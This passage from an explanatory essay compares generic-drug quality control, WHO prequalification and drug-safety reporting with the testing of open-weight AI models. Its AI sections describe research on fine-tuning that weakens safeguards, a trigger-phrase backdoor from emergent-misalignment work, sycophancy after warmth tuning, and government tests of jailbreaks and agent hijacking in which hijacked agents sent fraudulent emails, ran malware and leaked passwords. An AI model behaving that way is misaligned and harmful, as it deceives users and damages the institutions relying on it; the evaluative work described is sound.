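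Companies that sought prequalification were probably better to begin with, so this is not quite a controlled experiment. The rates are also not national averages, because the survey teams chose samples partly by set criteria. Still, the gap is large, and it separates two groups of producers rather than copies from originals.

Other details suggest that the problems began with manufacturing and regulation. Tablets from the same batch often gave different results, which Sabartova and colleagues took as a sign of poor manufacturing practice. They did not find that medicines systematically got worse on the way to the patient. In a parallel survey of Madagascar, Senegal and Uganda, a brand that failed in one country was likely to fail in another, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Almost half of antimalarials in Senegal are substandard* (2010). All the public-sector medicines tested in Uganda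 passed, which suggests that a poor country can buy good medicines.

Local approval did not always indicate good quality. In Ghana, medicines registered with the regulator failed quality tests more often than unregistered ones. Locally made products also tended to do worse than imports in the six countries, so governments that want to make medicines at home may need stricter checks on their own factories than on foreign ones.

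### Cancer medicines in four African countries

The 2025 study of cancer medicines covered a market without the large donor programmes that buy HIV drugs. Researchers from the University of Notre Dame and several African institutions collected 251 samples of seven drugs from 12 hospitals and 25 pharmacies in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya and Malawi. Some of these sites did not know they were taking part. The researchers measured the active ingredient in each product and compared it with the label.

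Medical Brief's *Africa bears brunt of substandard cancer drugs with 20% fail rate* summarizes a study in which 32 of 191 distinct lots of cancer drugs failed, or about one in six. The drug content ranged from 28% to 120% of the stated amount. Too little lets a cancer grow, and too much can poison the patient. Visual inspection of the product and packaging, the usual check in the region, caught only three of the 32 bad lots. Expired drugs did not fail more often than unexpired ones, and drugs from pharmacies did not fail more often than those from hospitals.

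Seventeen companies made the failing drugs, 16 of them in India. All eight samples of one drug from Venus Remedies failed, and six contained less than half the stated amount. The company called the results scientifically implausible and suggested poor storage might be to blame. Medical Brief replies that poor storage should have damaged other products in the study too.

The researchers blame high demand, weak regulators, and poor manufacture, distribution and storage. According to Wampler's *In sub-Saharan Africa, 1 in 6 cancer medications found to be defective*, no regulator's laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa was testing cancer drugs to the standard that official decisions require. The study did not cover South Africa, where the regulator said that the brands named in it were neither registered nor on sale (SAHPRA, 2025).

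The study cannot show that copying caused the failures, because it compared each drug with its label, not with the originator's version. Indian companies also made the HIV drugs that passed. Differences in who bought and checked the two groups of medicines seem to explain the failures better. Even so, patients received bad copies, and a hospital pharmacist who knew that Indian HIV tablets were good would have been wrong to trust every Indian product.

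### Matched generics from India and the United States

Ball and four colleagues asked whether American patients did equally well on generics that the FDA had approved as equivalent. They matched the drugs by active ingredient, form and route of administration, and identified each drug's factory from a public database of drug labels because the FDA keeps that information confidential. The comparison covered 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, mainly the United States, according to *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*.

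The drugs from emerging economies had 54% more reports of serious harm, such as hospital admission, disability or death. The researchers adjusted for the volume sold, according to a release from the Kelley School of Business. Older generics, whose prices have fallen because of competition, accounted for the whole difference.

Copying cannot explain the gap, because every drug in the comparison was a copy. If Indian factories were simply worse, their newer generics should show the gap too. Price pressure is a better explanation but not a complete one, because American factories making old generics face it too and had fewer reports. The most plausible reading is that low prices tempt companies to cut corners and weaker supervision lets more of them do it.

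The researchers counted reports of harm and did not test any tablets. A report does not prove that the drug caused the injury, and patients, doctors and companies file reports unevenly. Ball responds, correctly, that random errors in the database would hide a difference between the two groups, not create one. But the errors would not be random if drugs from one country went to sicker patients, or if companies in that country handled complaints differently. The study also left out brand-name drugs, so it can't show whether they did better than either group.

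### Ranbaxy's false data

Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, came closest to confirming the originators' warnings. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy manager, told the FDA that the company had invented data to get its medicines approved. On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in fines and settlements.

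Ranbaxy admitted to selling adulterated batches of drugs made in India in 2005 and 2006. It had also given the FDA false dates for stability tests, which show how long a medicine keeps. It ran some of these tests within days of each other and reported them as months apart.

HIV medicines were affected too. In November 2004, Ranbaxy withdrew all of its HIV drugs from the WHO's prequalified list after finding discrepancies in the data meant to prove bioequivalence. The bioequivalence limits of 80% and 125% don't protect patients if the blood samples are fictitious, so the regulator has to check the laboratory as well as its results.

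In a similar case at the end of 2022, FDA inspectors at a factory of Intas, another Indian company, saw staff shredding quality records and pouring acid on them, according to *Cancer drugs fail quality tests* (Eccles, Milivojevic and Sapkota, 2025).

But originators have broken the same rules. In 2010 a subsidiary of GSK, one of the world's largest originators, pleaded guilty over its factory in Puerto Rico, and GSK paid $750 million, 50% more than Ranbaxy paid. The factory had made tablets of the antidepressant Paxil CR that could split, leaving some patients with a piece that contained no drug. GSK is now the main owner of ViiV, whose licence requires generic producers to meet strict quality standards.

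### The contaminated syrups

The worst deaths came from cough and fever syrups, not new medicines. These syrups need a sweet, harmless liquid such as propylene glycol or glycerine to keep the drug dissolved. Two industrial solvents, diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, look similar and cost less. Both destroy the kidneys, and small children are especially vulnerable.

About 70 children died in The Gambia in 2022, most of them under five. The WHO linked the deaths to syrups from an Indian company, Maiden, which denied responsibility. In Indonesia, more than 200 died in 2022 and 2023 after taking syrups made by local companies. A supplier there had sold industrial solvent as pharmaceutical propylene glycol. In Uzbekistan, more than 60 died after taking products from another Indian company, Marion Biotech.

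In the autumn of 2025, more than 20 children died in India, mostly in the state of Madhya Pradesh, after taking a syrup called Coldrif. Officials found that the syrup was 48.6% diethylene glycol, when the usual limit is 0.1%. The WHO issued alerts after these poisonings, when many of the children had already died.

The ingredients in these syrups, such as paracetamol, had been off patent for decades, so stricter patent rules would not have kept the factories out of the business. No compulsory licence was involved. In 1937, long before India had a generic industry, more than 100 Americans died after a US company dissolved an antibacterial drug in the same solvent, diethylene glycol, without testing the mixture for safety.

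Every factory could have caught the contamination by testing each delivery of solvent, as good manufacturing practice requires. India has repeatedly extended the deadline for small producers to meet its revised manufacturing standards. In March 2026, some five months after the Coldrif deaths, factories that met the standards were still operating alongside those that did not, according to Abrol, John and Singh (2026), in *The quality challenge for generic medicines in India*.

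Abrol and colleagues attribute the problem partly to changes in the industry after India accepted TRIPS. Large companies began relying on small, often poorly equipped producers to supply the home market and countries with weak regulators, and India imported more of its raw materials from China. Abrol and colleagues want the state to give small factories technical help as well as inspect them, since closing them all would remove the supply. If they are right about the cause, stronger patent rules may have made quality worse in some markets, the opposite of what originator companies predicted.

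### Heparin and the brand-name supply chain

In early 2008 American patients began to have severe allergic reactions to heparin, a blood thinner that hospitals use during dialysis and surgery. The supplier, a large US company called Baxter, used raw heparin made from pig intestines processed in China. Somewhere along the supply chain, someone had mixed in a cheaper, chemically altered substance. The standard purity test did not detect it because it behaved like heparin. The FDA counted 81 deaths that might have been linked to the contaminated drug.

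Baxter was an established Western company that buyers trusted, though not an originator in the strict sense, because heparin is an old drug with no patent. Its name on the label did not protect the supply chain. Roche had a similar problem with Viracept, an HIV medicine it sold under its own brand in Europe. It recalled the drug there in 2007 after a chemical that can damage DNA formed in a tank that workers had not dried properly.

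The heparin case also showed a weakness of purity tests, which detect only substances that their designers thought of or that happen to behave differently from the real drug. Whoever adulterated the heparin probably chose a substance that would pass the tests.

### Where quality held

Generic HIV medicines kept their quality in the official supply systems of the African countries the WHO surveyed. So did prequalified malaria medicines and the medicines in Uganda's public clinics. In each case, a buyer with money or authority insisted on outside checks. Newer generics sold in the United States also showed no extra harm when they came from India.

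Quality was much worse among malaria medicines without prequalification in Nigeria, Ghana and Cameroon, and among cancer drugs in the four countries studied. It was worst among cheap syrups from small factories. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Which brands of asparaginase are substandard?* reports that at least a dozen brands of this childhood leukaemia drug have proved to be of poor quality, and that suppliers have shipped them to more than 90 countries. In these markets patients and doctors could not judge a drug's quality, and nobody with the power to refuse it was testing it properly.

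Weak supervision and price pressure therefore explain the record better than copying does. The access side of the AI debate can fairly say the original drug makers' general warning was wrong. But the good results came from copying under inspection, so they do not support distributing a product nobody inspects. The restriction side can point to deaths, though most were caused by medicines that had been free of patents for decades.

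### Can anyone test an altered model for sameness?

Checking that a copy of an AI model's weights is unaltered is easier than testing a drug. A developer can publish a short digital fingerprint of the file, and anyone can check in minutes that a downloaded copy matches it exactly. A match doesn't guarantee equally good answers, because hosts can run the same weights differently and get worse results, as Moonshot found.

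Fine-tuning changes the weights on purpose, so the fingerprint no longer matches. A hospital that has trained a model on its own records wants it to know more about the hospital's work but still refuse dangerous requests and get its facts right. The drug record suggests that a tester could adapt the drug method by giving the original and the altered copy the same questions, comparing their error rates and setting limits on the difference.

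Deciding what to measure is harder for AI models than for medicines. Blood levels work for medicines because the same molecule at the same concentration should have the same effect wherever it was made, so one measurement stands in for many effects. No known measurement does this for a model, and a copy can match the original on one set of questions but behave very differently on another.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute (2025) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer and more sympathetic. The altered models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals', and they were more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, so a buyer who checked only the benchmarks would have accepted the altered models.

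Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on the narrow task of writing code with hidden security flaws. Some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect was weaker in several other models, and most people who adapt a model do not train it on flawed code, so 20% is not a normal failure rate. In one version, the bad behaviour appeared only when the question contained a particular phrase. A tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong, much as the laboratories found nothing wrong with the heparin.

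Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and many users remove them on purpose. A randomly chosen variant on a sharing site therefore most likely has weaker safeguards than the original, though nobody has measured how much weaker.

Some safeguards survive changes to a model better than others. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts on dangerous biology from the training data before training a model, instead of teaching the finished model to refuse. Later attempts to train in the missing knowledge were much less successful than with ordinary models, even after 10,000 training steps. But the models were small, with about seven billion weights, and could still use dangerous information that a user included in the question. Developers of the largest models would have to apply the method from the start, since it cannot repair weights that are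 already public.

An institution that wants its copy of a model to stay safe can probably learn more from good manufacturing practice than from bioequivalence. A ministry can record the data it used, test the model again whenever it changes, including when it moves to a new host, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails. It would have to pay for this after every change, whereas a tablet maker proves bioequivalence once and then only has to keep the process steady.

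## Who inspects when producers are in many countries

Generic HIV and malaria medicines were mostly good where a buyer insisted on outside checks, but around 2000 it was unclear who could do them. Most international buyers doubted that India's regulators could vouch for the country's generics, and the importing countries were rarely better able to check them. The WHO estimated that only a third of medicines regulators met proper standards ('t Hoen, Hogerzeil and colleagues, 2014, *A quiet revolution in global public health*).

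The WHO assessed vaccines for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, but only from countries whose regulators had also passed an assessment. When it extended this prequalification to medicines in 2001, it dropped that condition, so a well-run factory could qualify even if its own government's inspectors were weak.

### How a medicine gets on the list, and off it

1. The WHO publishes a list of medicines it wants to assess, based on its treatment guidelines and its list of essential medicines. Any company that makes one can apply.
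2. The company submits a dossier on the purity of the ingredients, how long the product keeps in a tropical climate, and the blood tests that show bioequivalence.
3. Assessors from richer and poorer countries review the dossier. If it satisfies them, inspectors visit the factory and, where necessary, the contract laboratory that ran the blood tests.
4. If everything passes, the WHO adds the product to a public list and publishes summaries of the assessment and the inspection.
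5. Inspectors return to the factory later, and the WHO follows up complaints and failed quality tests. It can take a product off the list, or the company can withdraw it.

The WHO can process a complete application in as little as three months. By 2013 it had listed more than 350 medicines on a budget of about $15 million a year. It had removed only 20, mostly at the manufacturer's request. By the end of 2025 the list had grown to more than 1,700 health products, including vaccines, diagnostic tests and bed nets, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026).

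### Why companies applied

The WHO is not a regulator and cannot close a factory. Each country still decides whether to allow a listed medicine. Companies applied for listing because they wanted to sell to the big international buyers.

Tuberculosis drugs had no such buyer. In 1999 the WHO received a small South African study of tablets that combined several TB drugs. All ten samples seemed to contain rifampicin, the most important ingredient, but patients could not absorb it from six of them. The researchers never published the results. The WHO made these combination tablets its first priority for prequalification, but the main international TB buyers were slow to accept the findings and kept buying without adequate checks.

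The outcome was different for HIV medicines because of the Global Fund, which donors created in 2002 to pay for treatment of AIDS, TB and malaria. It would pay only for products that the WHO had prequalified or a stringent regulator had approved. 't Hoen and colleagues call this the most important reason the WHO's prequalification programme survived and grew. By 2008, 85% to 88% of the HIV medicines bought by the Global Fund and two other large funders were prequalified.

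The checks also saved money by letting buyers choose cheap generics with some confidence. One estimate for basic HIV treatment was that each dollar spent on prequalification saved $200. A later assessment of the programme, cited in Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification*, put the savings at 30 to 40 times its cost. Both figures depend on guesses about what buyers would have paid otherwise, but the programme clearly cost little for what it did.

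### Washington and the WHO in 2004

In December 2003 the WHO prequalified a Cipla tablet that combined three HIV drugs. Patients took one tablet twice a day, and the treatment cost less than $140 per patient per year. The same treatment from the brand-name companies took six pills a day and cost at least $562. A different company had developed each drug, and none of the three sold the combination.

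Industry groups objected that the WHO had no original tablet to compare Cipla's copy with, and that Cipla should therefore run new clinical trials. The US government had just started PEPFAR, a $15 billion AIDS programme, and would not buy generics based on the WHO's assessment. PEPFAR's head, Randall Tobias, a former chief executive of the originator Eli Lilly, said "nobody really knows" whether the combined tablets matched the originals.

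In March 2004 regulators from 23 countries met in Botswana and largely settled what evidence a combined tablet needed. They agreed that if doctors had already used its three medicines together successfully, the maker didn't need to run new trials. It had to show only that each ingredient reached the blood as it did when patients took the original medicines separately.

Two months later the FDA opened a fast review for generic HIV drugs. It gave "tentative" approval to products that met American standards but that patents kept off the American market. PEPFAR could then buy them for use abroad. The WHO's supporters saw this as a competing scheme, since the FDA would repeat the WHO's work.

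The WHO's own inspectors then gave the sceptics evidence. In May they telephoned from India to report that the bioequivalence studies for an important Cipla product were seriously deficient and possibly fraudulent. The WHO's Executive Board was meeting then, and officials feared the news would wreck the programme. They waited for written confirmation before removing the product, which gave the delegates time to go home. 't Hoen and colleagues defend the delay, though one of them, Hans Hogerzeil, directed the WHO department responsible.

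In August the WHO removed three more products, all Ranbaxy combinations. Clayden's *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list* reports that Ranbaxy withdrew its remaining seven HIV products on 9 November, and that Hetero, another Indian company, withdrew six ten days later. Including two from Cipla, 18 products had left the list in about six months.

In a statement quoted in The Scientist's *AIDS drugs off WHO list*, the WHO said that the Ranbaxy products it had delisted met quality specifications but lacked proof of bioequivalence. It had not found them ineffective. It advised patients to switch to other listed products if they could, and otherwise to keep taking the delisted ones, because stopping treatment was more dangerous. This confused many national AIDS programmes, and UNICEF refused a consignment that a supplier had already shipped.

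Cipla repeated its studies, and the WHO put its two products back on the list on 30 November, according to UN News' *UN health agency reinstates two de-listed AIDS antiretroviral drugs* (2004). 't Hoen and colleagues write that Cipla did not submit genuine studies, which is hard to reconcile with the relisting unless they mean the original studies. *The Lancet* said the episode showed that the WHO programme "has teeth that can bite rapidly".

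### Prices, supply and motives

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the cost of the four treatments that the WHO recommended for poorer countries. The table gives the results from its report *Global HIV/AIDS Epidemic* (2005), in dollars per patient per year at mid-2004 prices. The last column includes generics that neither the WHO nor a stringent regulator had approved.

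| Treatment | PEPFAR | Global Fund, World Bank, UNICEF | Cheapest generally available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stavudine, lamivudine, nevirapine (the WHO's first choice) | 562 | 219 | 150 |
| Zidovudine, lamivudine, nevirapine | 675 | 307 | 225 |
| Stavudine, lamivudine, efavirenz | 471 | 471 | 433 |
| Zidovudine, lamivudine, efavirenz | 584 | 544 | 506 |

For the first-choice treatment, buying only checked products added at most $69 per patient per year to the cheapest price, and refusing to accept the WHO's checks added another $343. GAO calculated that the extra $343 could cost PEPFAR more than $170 million over five years for every 100,000 patients. It did not judge whether the original drugs were better. The State Department complained that some of the cheapest drugs were not on sale in all the countries concerned.

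Washington had reason to be cautious. The State Department pointed to the Ranbaxy and Hetero withdrawals and argued that patients abroad deserved the same assurance as Americans. Poor-quality HIV drugs also let the virus become resistant, which makes later treatment more expensive. Ranbaxy's guilty plea years later gave further reason for suspicion.

But the administration had refused WHO-approved generics before anyone knew about the flawed studies. It could also have sent American inspectors to strengthen the WHO's programme instead of setting up its own. A 1961 law was another barrier. It prohibited spending US aid money on a foreign-made drug that was under patent in the United States unless the patent owner agreed. The AIDS coordinator could override the law and said he would do so "as necessary", but GAO found that one generic company was hesitating to apply to the FDA because it had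 no promise that PEPFAR would buy its drugs.

Waning, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment*, found that the FDA first approved a generic three-in-one tablet in mid-2006, about two and a half years after the WHO did. Generics accounted for only about 5% of PEPFAR's drug budget in 2004 and 2005, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

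Generics then rose from 15% of the packs PEPFAR bought in 2005 to 89% in 2008, and saved about $323 million over those four years, according to *Use of generic antiretroviral agents and cost savings in PEPFAR treatment programs*. The median price of the WHO's first-choice treatment across donor-funded purchases fell from $484 in 2002 to $88 in 2008. The WHO and the FDA also began to share the work of reviewing medicines. By February 2010, 41% of the medicines on the WHO's list were there because the FDA had reviewed them, according to *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries*.

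The doubts were therefore partly prudent and partly protective of the originators. Checking the blood studies was prudent. A government interested only in protecting originators would probably not have built a route that led to PEPFAR buying mostly generics. But refusing the checks that other donors accepted was harder to justify on safety grounds, and it gave the originators about two more years of sales to the largest national AIDS programme.

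### Medicines and countries outside the system

Prequalification covers only the medicines that the WHO invites manufacturers to submit. Researchers bought 260 samples of 13 common medicines in two Nigerian states (*Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria*). The programme included only four of the 13 medicines, and none of the samples was a prequalified product. The WHO has recently begun to assess insulin and some cancer drugs, but a pharmacy that buys cheap antibiotics for local customers still has no funder like the Global Fund to set quality requirements for what it buys.

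National regulators have to cover everything else. The WHO rates them on a four-point scale, where level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system and level 4 means an advanced one that keeps improving. In 2018 only 50 of the WHO's 194 members could enforce adequate quality checks, according to *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme*. In 2026 the WHO still said 70% of countries had weak or inadequate systems. Senegal and Rwanda were only the seventh and eighth African countries to reach level 3 for medicines, GMP Publishing reported.

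A country's overall rating can also mislead. WHO's *List of transitional WLAs*, which names regulators that others may rely on for now, includes Tanzania's regulator for medicines but Vietnam's only for vaccines.

India has far more to inspect than any of these countries. Its central regulator approves new drugs and controls imports, but state governments license most of the factories. A factory in one state can therefore supply patients in another whose officials have no authority over it. The contaminated syrup Coldrif, for example, was made in Tamil Nadu, but most of the children who died lived in Madhya Pradesh.

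India's central regulator has about 2,000 staff, not all of them inspectors, for more than 10,000 factories and a million pharmacies, according to a Reuters figure in China Daily's *Indian generic drugs face pressure* (2026). China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper with no reason to flatter Indian industry, but it also gives a reason for India's slow enforcement. More than 60% of smaller companies could close if they miss the deadline for meeting manufacturing standards, which could cause shortages of antibiotics and painkillers.

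African governments are trying to pool their inspectors. The African Medicines Agency, based in Rwanda, has operated since October 2025 under a 2019 treaty. It opened its technical committees on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). That week it also launched two hubs, one to train regulators and one to help manufacturers prepare their products for approval. Obinna's *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state* (2026) reported that Nigeria had become the 34th country to ratify the treaty. That left 21 African Union members outside it.

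The agency's director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, wrote in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that manufacturers want to reach several African markets without a separate process in each. She also stressed that the agency would not replace national regulators. It can share assessments and spread skills, but governments can ignore its advice. The agency is too new to show any effect on the quality of medicines.

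### Who tests open-weight models

In AI, the nearest equivalents to WHO inspectors are government institutes that test models. The US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain has the AI Security Institute. Neither can forbid a release. They test closed models before release only if the developers cooperate, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time in the British institute's tests, according to CEPS.

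Inspectors can download open weights and test them without anyone's permission. But by then everyone else can download them too, and the current US pre-release review leaves out open-weight models.

In November 2024 the United States, Britain and eight other members launched a network of AI safety institutes. Kenya was the only African member, and China did not take part. The institutes' first joint exercise used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see whether testers in different countries could follow a common method. The network has no authority over developers and keeps no list of approved models.

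American states have gone a little further than the federal government. California's law on advanced models took effect in January 2026, and New York's will follow in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose information about their models, but neither lets a regulator stop a release, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act applies in full to open models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can test a model itself, fine the developer, and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Just Security reports that enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

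These powers have two weaknesses. Just Security points out that neither the Act nor the guidance on it specifies how much a developer must reduce a risk, so companies still largely decide for themselves. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there, but CEPS argues that this achieves little once copies of the weights are circulating. CEPS wants the Commission's AI Office to be able to test models for dangerous hacking abilities itself, without relying on developers' reports. Europe would then at least have its own test results for foreign models.

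### A US government test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 sets of tests, some public and some private ones that it had developed with universities and federal agencies.

The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also calculated that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap.

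The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI tried a common jailbreak on openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CEPS reports that Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, had also found an earlier DeepSeek model easy to jailbreak.

CAISI also tested "agent hijacking". An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may follow instructions that an attacker has planted there, as if they came from its user. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

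Hijacking probably matters more than jailbreaking to a ministry choosing an open-weight model. A hijacked agent harms the institution that installed it, as a bad tablet harms the patient. A jailbreak test is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, since users can strip the safeguards from any downloaded weights.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as evidence of American superiority and warned against relying on foreign AI. The numbers may be right, but the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also promotes American exports. The DeepSeek models tested are now more than a year old, and the company has replaced them.

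### Who could insist on a test

The Global Fund required medicines to pass a common test, but no large buyer requires this of open-weight models. Several institutions could, though this is an inference from the drug record. The closest published proposal, *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device*, asks whether a prequalification scheme like the WHO's would help poorer countries adopt medical AI software.

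Governments buy a lot of software and could refuse any service built on an untested model. This would mainly put pressure on hosting companies and on the firms that adapt models for public offices. Governments would have less leverage over developers than the Global Fund had over drug manufacturers, because the Fund paid the manufacturers and a government pays nothing to download weights. A developer such as Moonshot, which wants a share of what hosts earn, would still face some pressure.

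Cloud companies could refuse to host models that had not passed inspection. Just Security suggests that governments require a risk assessment for access to large amounts of computing, which cloud companies would have to enforce. That proposal is aimed at training, so it would do little about a model trained in China on Chinese-controlled hardware, but the same condition could apply to hosting. Some cloud companies also sell their own models, so they should not decide which rivals' models pass.

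An insurer could charge less to a hospital that used a tested model. The dolutegravir licence already relies partly on insurance, since it requires generic producers to carry product liability cover. But insurers would need a record of past claims to set a price, and there is little record for adapted AI models. Someone who runs a model privately has no reason to buy insurance.

The best equivalent of the Global Fund would be whoever pays for chips and hosting in countries that cannot afford them. A development bank that financed a national AI service could require the service to use tested models and to repeat the tests after each change. Countries would accept this condition to get the money, as AIDS programmes accepted prequalification, though those that want AI free of foreign conditions might well refuse.

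Any such rule for AI models would protect its buyers less than the Global Fund's rule did. The Fund's rule left bad medicines in street markets, but those didn't make the Fund's own patients less safe. An attacker with an untested model, however, can harm a ministry that uses a tested one.

### Relying on a rival's tests

Most countries cannot test large models themselves, so they would have to rely on others' results. They already do this with medicines. The WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports with national regulators, which can then approve a listed product without repeating the work. Sharing AI testing is harder when the most active government tester is American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

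The 2004 dispute is a mildly encouraging precedent. The US government distrusted the WHO and set up its own review, yet within six years the two programs were sharing results, and a country could accept a drug that either had approved. But both programs were checking the same things, and the United States was a member of the WHO. The American and Chinese governments would find it easier to agree on whether a model leaks passwords than on whether it tells the truth about Taiwan.

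Other countries can repeat a test of open weights more easily than a factory inspection. A ministry in Nairobi cannot repeat an inspection of a factory in Hyderabad, but it can download the file that CAISI tested and, if CAISI publishes the test, run it again, so a false result would be easy to expose. This works less well for private tests, which institutes keep secret partly so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. In 2011 the WHO and the FDA agreed to exchange confidential information, and AI institutes could do the same with countries they trust to keep a test secret.

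A country that trusts neither power would want a tester that belonged to neither. Prequalification gained acceptance partly because its teams came from both richer and poorer countries and worked to published standards. But in 2013 it got 80% to 90% of its budget from two funders, the Gates Foundation and UNITAID. An AI equivalent would also need funding, and the governments and companies most able to provide it are the ones whose models would be tested.

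## Finding harm after release and withdrawing the product

Even a trustworthy test cannot find every fault before a product goes on sale. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of missing a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, and a factory can spoil a later batch. Regulators therefore keep collecting and analysing reports of harm, a practice called pharmacovigilance, and try to recall any bad product they find.

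### From a doctor's report to a signal

The international system dates from thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness around 1960 and that caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Doctors in several countries saw cases, but nobody pooled them. The WHO responded in 1968 by setting up a programme through which countries share individual reports, according to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft from an international body that writes guidelines on drug safety.

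A doctor or nurse who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient fills in a form with the patient's details, the medicine, the reaction and the dates. Patients can report too, and companies must pass on any reports they receive. The national centre, usually part of the drug regulator, checks the form, codes the medicine and the reaction in standard terms, and judges how likely it is that the medicine caused the reaction. It then sends the report to VigiBase, the WHO's shared database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs.

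Analysts search the database for signals, which are combinations of a medicine and a reaction that turn up more often than expected. Specialists then read the individual cases behind each signal. If they are convinced, the regulator may add a warning to the label, restrict who can take the medicine, or withdraw it.

VigiBase held about 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025, or about 39.5 million without duplicates, according to *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026). About 70% of the reports had arrived in the previous ten years.

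### A reporting ratio, worked through

Analysts seldom know how many people took a medicine, so they usually cannot calculate how often it causes harm. Instead, they compare the share of reports about that medicine that mention a particular harm with the share for other medicines.

In an invented example, a database holds 400 reports about a blood-pressure drug, and 12 of them (3%) describe liver injury. Among the 99,600 reports about all other medicines, 996 (1%) describe liver injury. The proportional reporting ratio is 3% ÷ 1% = 3.

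Twelve reports could be a coincidence, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/12 − 1/400 + 1/996 − 1/99,600) = 0.286. Multiplying by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of e^0.561, or about 1.75, so the interval runs from 3 ÷ 1.75 = 1.7 to 3 × 1.75 = 5.3. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a combination as a signal if it has at least five reports and the bottom of the interval is above 1, so this one qualifies.

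A signal is a reason to investigate, and the drug itself may turn out to be harmless. Suppose four companies make it, and each is the subject of 100 of the reports. Three companies have one report of liver injury each, which is the normal rate. The fourth has nine because an impurity got into its tablets. Analysts who can tell the companies apart will find a ratio of about 9 for the fourth company and about 1 for the others. Without that information, they will find a ratio of 3 for the drug as a whole, and may put a warning on all four companies' labels.

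The signal disappears when there are enough producers. In each row of the table, every company has 100 reports. One company has nine reports of liver injury, and each of the others has one.

| Producers | Reports on the drug | Reports of liver injury | Ratio | Bottom of interval | Signal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 12 | 3.0 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 20 | 2,000 | 28 | 1.4 | 0.96 | No |

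The bad company's tablets are equally dangerous in all three rows. Once there are 20 producers, analysts can find the problem only if the reports include the manufacturer's name.

### Missing reports and missing names

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to the authorities. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked for reactions systematically and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. Among studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was still 85%.

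Under-reporting doesn't necessarily change the ratio. If doctors fail to report 94% of cases for every drug and reaction, both percentages stay the same. But it does reduce the number of reports, so a rare reaction may never reach five. Under-reporting is also uneven, because doctors are more likely to report a reaction they have recently read about.

Poorer countries contribute few of the reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that, excluding Covid-19 vaccine reports, 43.7% of VigiBase reports came from the Americas, 26.7% from Europe and 4.1% from the WHO's South-East Asia region, which includes India. The WHO's African region, home to about one in seven of the world's people, supplied 1.6%. Reporting is rising from a low base. A Ghanaian study by Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), also called *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gives an increase from 13 to 126 reports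 per million people between 2012 and 2018.

Regulators also have to analyse the reports they collect. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* (Menang, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 specialists in 34 countries and interviewed nine more. It found that many countries do not analyse much of what they collect because they lack the procedures, structures and knowledge. One regulator said that people had begun to ask "where are the fruits" of all the data. In May 2026 the World Health Assembly took up the problem in a resolution on "smart, efficient pharmacovigilance", according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification* page.

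Menang and colleagues add that most safety decisions in these countries follow decisions in richer ones. Following them works well for a fault like thalidomide's, which is in the molecule and appears wherever people take the drug, but it does not help with a contaminated batch that a factory has shipped only to poorer countries.

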